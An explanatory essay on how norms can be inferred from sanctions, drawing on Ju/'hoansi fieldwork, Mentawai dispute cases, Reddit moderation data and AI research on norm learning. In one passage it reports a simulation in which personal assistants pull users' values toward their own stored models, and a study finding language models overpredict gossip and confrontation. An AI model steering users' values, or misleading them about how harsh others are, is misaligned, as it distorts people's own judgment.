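Formal disputes are rare, but people criticise one another often enough for a researcher to count the instances. In *Norm Enforcement among the Ju/'hoansi Bushmen*, Wiessner (2005) counted them in 308 conversations among the Ju/'hoansi, a people of the Kalahari. She recorded about half the conversations in Botswana in 1974, when the Ju/'hoansi there lived mainly by hunting and gathering, and the rest in permanent villages in Namibia in 1996 and 1997. She took notes on everything people discussed during blocks of three or four hours, but left out blocks when people were drunk.

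People criticised someone in 171 of the conversations (56%) and praised someone in 22 (7%). The table shows what they criticised. Some conversations included more than one complaint.

| Subject of the complaint | Number | Share made by three or more people together |
|---|---|---|
| Neglecting relatives | 43 | 28% |
| Repeated stinginess, greed or laziness | 32 | 84% |
| Acting like a big shot | 29 | 100% |
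| Making trouble, such as malicious gossip | 27 | 78% |
| Keeping apart from the group | 26 | 100% |
| Land and politics | 22 | 95% |
| Drunkenness | 21 | 100% |
| Inappropriate sexual behaviour | 20 | 85% |
| Complaints that others put down to jealousy | 15 | 53% |

These numbers depend on both how often people did each thing and how much others minded. Gurven reports that people in the more modern Tsimane villages often complain about neighbours who do not share meat. These villagers may care more about sharing than other Tsimane do, or they may see less of it.

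Praise was a poor guide to what Ju/'hoansi valued. They shared food widely, but Wiessner heard someone praise generosity only once. She explains that even a "thank you" would imply that sharing was more than routine, and could suggest that the receiver was in debt. Some AI assistants are trained partly on approval, in the form of thumbs-up ratings. A program trained only on approval from Ju/'hoansi would have learned that they admired hunting, music and healing, but almost nothing about their duty to share.

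People did not always criticise what they disliked. Only five complaints were about low effort, although every camp had able people who produced far less than others. These people were less respected and had fewer chances to marry and fewer exchange partners. These are also sanctions, but most of them would not appear in a record of conversations.

The people who minded most did not always complain. Women made all eight complaints about how someone had shared meat. The men kept quiet, because a quarrel between men could turn violent, but they said in private that they would give the offender nothing from their next kill.

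Everyone present joined in for only 43 of 128 group criticisms. Some of those who stayed out disagreed with the criticism, but others kept quiet to protect a relationship, or out of loyalty to a relative they thought deserved it. The recognised owner of the land, the most respected person in a camp, stayed out of 28 of the 45 group criticisms he or she witnessed. This weakens Holleman's argument about elders who watch without objecting, at least where people expect a good leader to mediate.

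Some complaints had little to do with the supposed offence. When listeners thought a complaint was just jealousy, they eventually told the complainer to be quiet, so a program that also recorded listeners' responses could learn to discount it. A campaign against an ageing village leader would be harder to interpret. People complained a great deal about how much tea and sugar he consumed in secret, but Wiessner thought the real issue was a struggle for power. Each time his reputation was about to hit a new low, he killed a large animal and shared the meat, or performed brilliantly for tourists, and regained his influence.

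Support from others made criticism more effective. When one person complained alone, the target showed no visible response 63% of the time, compared with 30% when a group complained. Even so, nobody in these conversations punished anyone for refusing to join in.

### Three offices with the same record

A person can therefore escape a sanction at several points:

P(sanction) = P(others know) × P(someone objects, if they know) × P(others back the objection)

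Suppose three offices each have 1,000 false sick days a year, when someone calls in sick but is well. A program has each office's count of false sick days and reprimands.

| Office | Colleagues know | Someone objects | Others back the objection | Reprimands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerant | 80% | 5% | 50% | 20 |
| Secretive | 5% | 80% | 50% | 20 |
| Unequal | 80% | 50% | 5% | 20 |

In the tolerant office, hardly anyone minds false sick days. In the secretive one, most people would mind if they found out. In the unequal one, the people who take false sick days are the owner's friends, so colleagues complain but almost nobody dares to support the complaints. The reprimand rate is 2% in all three. If the program infers from this rate that false sick days are acceptable, it will be right about only the tolerant office.

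More data would help distinguish the three explanations. Suppose a leaked calendar reveals every false sick day, and colleagues then react as they did before. The secretive office would now issue 400 reprimands (1,000 × 0.8 × 0.5), while the other two would issue 25 each. This would identify the secretive office but would not distinguish tolerance from power. A log of complaints that led to no action would do that, since colleagues make 400 complaints a year in the unequal office and 40 in the tolerant one.

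The three probabilities affect one another. Once colleagues in the unequal office learn that complaining is useless, they may object only 5% of the time. The log will then show 40 complaints there too, and there will be only two reprimands, so this office will look even more tolerant than the tolerant one. The program would have to learn what people say in private, or what happens after the owner's friends leave. In the Trobriands, Kima'i's neighbours knew of his affair and disapproved, but it became a crisis only after a rival accused him publicly.

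Victims may also drop or reduce a claim to save a relationship. *How justice works in a small-scale society* describes a man in Mentawai, Indonesia, whose great-uncle stole his pig. The man dropped the case when the great-uncle threatened to break off relations. In another case, a family whose cow had died in a deer trap asked for a smaller payment to stay on good terms with the people responsible.

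When researchers asked why a particular payment had been high or low, Mentawai often mentioned friendship, kinship or past favours. With one possible exception, nobody mentioned the concerns of third parties. Singh and Garfield (2022) conclude that formal penalties there do more to restore cooperation between two people than to enforce norms. A program that ranked offences by the size of the payment would therefore partly be measuring the relationship between the people involved.

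### A theory of norms based on sanctions

Some AI researchers nevertheless define norms by what people sanction. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, by Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), most of them at Google DeepMind, starts with conventions, which are patterns of behaviour that people repeat because of precedent. Sanctions, meaning approval or disapproval, can also follow such patterns. The paper defines a behaviour as normative if a conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it or discourages the alternative, and if this pattern extends across a large group of strangers and not just a family.

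By this definition, a rule that everyone recites but nobody enforces is not a norm. The definition covers both explicit and implicit norms. Leibo and colleagues call a norm explicit if people can state it as a rule, as with laws and proverbs. An implicit norm, such as how close to stand in conversation, is one that people cannot state precisely but can recognise in particular cases. A survey could easily miss such a norm, but a person who steps back when a stranger comes too close is reacting to a breach of it.

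They think this is a better basis for AI behaviour than the usual idea of alignment, in which an AI system does what its user intends. In their view, societies hold together by managing conflict between people who disagree, rather than by agreeing on goals. A chatbot therefore has to judge what is appropriate in each setting. A joke that suits a comedy forum may be out of place on a company's support page, even if the user asks for it.

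Leibo and colleagues acknowledge a weakness of the definition, which is that sanctions can stabilise bad behaviour as well as good. The offices raise a different problem for a theory about patterns of sanctioning, because a program that observes 20 reprimands still has to work out why there were not more. The theory also treats friends and family separately, because what is appropriate among them depends on what they have done for each other in the past. Most people in a Ju/'hoan camp were relatives or knew each other well, so much of the best evidence about everyday sanctions comes from outside the setting the definition was meant for.

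*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) expands the theory into a general account of how people decide what to do. It models a person as something like a language model, which decides what to do by completing the pattern of what a person like this does in a situation like this. People apply explicit norms by keeping the rule in mind and reasoning about it, much as a language model uses an instruction in its prompt. Implicit norms become part of long-term memory through experience, which is why people can follow them while distracted.

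Economists and many AI researchers instead treat a sanction as a cost. Suppose drivers who park outside a station have a 10% chance of a $50 fine, or $5 on average. If the fine is the only cost, a driver who cares only about money should park there whenever it is worth more than $5. On the pattern account, many drivers never do this calculation, because people like them don't park there. Leibo and colleagues argue that their theory can also explain the effects of incentives, and more simply, without a modeller having to assign a number to everything a person wants. But if both theories can explain the same behaviour, a record of who parked and who paid a fine may not show which is right.

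### Zaps and deleted comments

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions in decentralized multi-agent settings*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2023) had artificial agents learn norms in simulated worlds. In one of them, agents gathered berries, which grew better if most of the bushes were the same colour, but different agents preferred different colours. Agents could punish one another, and every punishment went into a public record. Each agent used the record to train a classifier to sort behaviour into what the group approves of and what it disapproves of. The agents also had a built-in motive to punish in line with the group.

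Shared norms emerged among these agents, and under some conditions the norms helped them cooperate. So agents can learn a norm from sanctions without anyone stating it. But the public record made norms much easier to learn than they are in an office or a village, where people hide both breaches and punishments. The motive to agree with the group could also strengthen a useless norm as easily as a useful one.

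Online communities offer something closer to a public record made by people. Leibo and colleagues note that moderators delete comments and ban users based partly on written rules and partly on common sense and their memory of earlier disruptions. In *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018) studied 2.8 million comments that moderators had removed from 100 large Reddit communities over ten months, looking for the norms behind the removals. Some norms, such as those against personal attacks and racist abuse, applied in almost all the communities. Others were shared by a group of communities or specific to one.

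The posted rules did not show how strictly moderators applied them. A rule such as "be civil" could cover a mild insult as well as a threat, and moderators might delete only the threat. Removals show what moderators dislike, but other members may disagree. In many communities, moderators removed criticism of moderators. A moderator needs no one's backing to delete a comment, so these removals may reflect power more than a norm that members share. A comment may stay up because it is acceptable or because no moderator has read it.

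Any such record also becomes outdated. Between Wiessner's two periods of fieldwork, complaints about neglected relatives declined after the government began to provide food and pensions, while criticism of drunkenness increased. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulate a related problem in which everyone has a personal assistant that keeps a model of their values. At each step the assistant updates its model:

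new model = (1 − λ) × old model + λ × the user's current values

If λ is 0.1 and a user's values change from 0 to 1 and stay there, the model reaches only 0.65 after ten steps. In the simulation, the assistant also pulls the user's values toward its model, which slows the user's change. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a strong, fixed pull can leave people with values that no longer suit their circumstances. Their simulation uses values rather than sanctions, but a moderation program trained on old deletions could similarly slow a community's change if it kept removing what members had come to accept.

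### Expecting too much punishment

Language models are trained on a great deal of writing about how people react to bad behaviour. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) tested what six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, had learned from it. Using 450 everyday situations from Reddit, such as a man who wears his friend's and brother's underwear, they asked the models and 871 Americans how observers would respond and how they should. The options included doing nothing, gossiping, confronting the person, telling an authority and staying away.

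People expected observers to do less the less close their relationship to the offender. Doing nothing made up 22% of responses for close friends and relatives, 38% for coworkers and acquaintances, and 60% for strangers. Confrontation fell from 35% to 12.5% and then to 8%. The models predicted too much punishment, especially gossip and verbal confrontation, though several predicted more inaction from strangers. When asked what observers should do instead of what they would do, the models shifted from gossip toward confrontation, while people still preferred restraint.

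The human answers are what people said observers would or should do, not records of actual sanctions. Rai and colleagues point out that people often overestimate how much others will enforce a norm. If the participants did so here, the models were even further from real behaviour than the comparison suggests.

The study cannot show where the bias comes from, because all six models had been trained to follow instructions. Rai and colleagues suggest that training text may contain more outrage than everyday restraint, or that later training may reward clear condemnation. The first explanation is plausible, because someone who confronts a rude stranger on a train may write about it that evening, while the passengers who said nothing will probably never mention it.

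If someone asks an assistant how colleagues will react to a mistake, the bias could lead it to predict gossip and confrontation when most of them would do nothing. The person may then hide something that nobody would have minded. Rai and colleagues worry that if many people got such answers, they could come to believe their communities were harsher than they are. More people might then conceal their breaches, leaving everyone with fewer chances to see how mild the usual reaction is.
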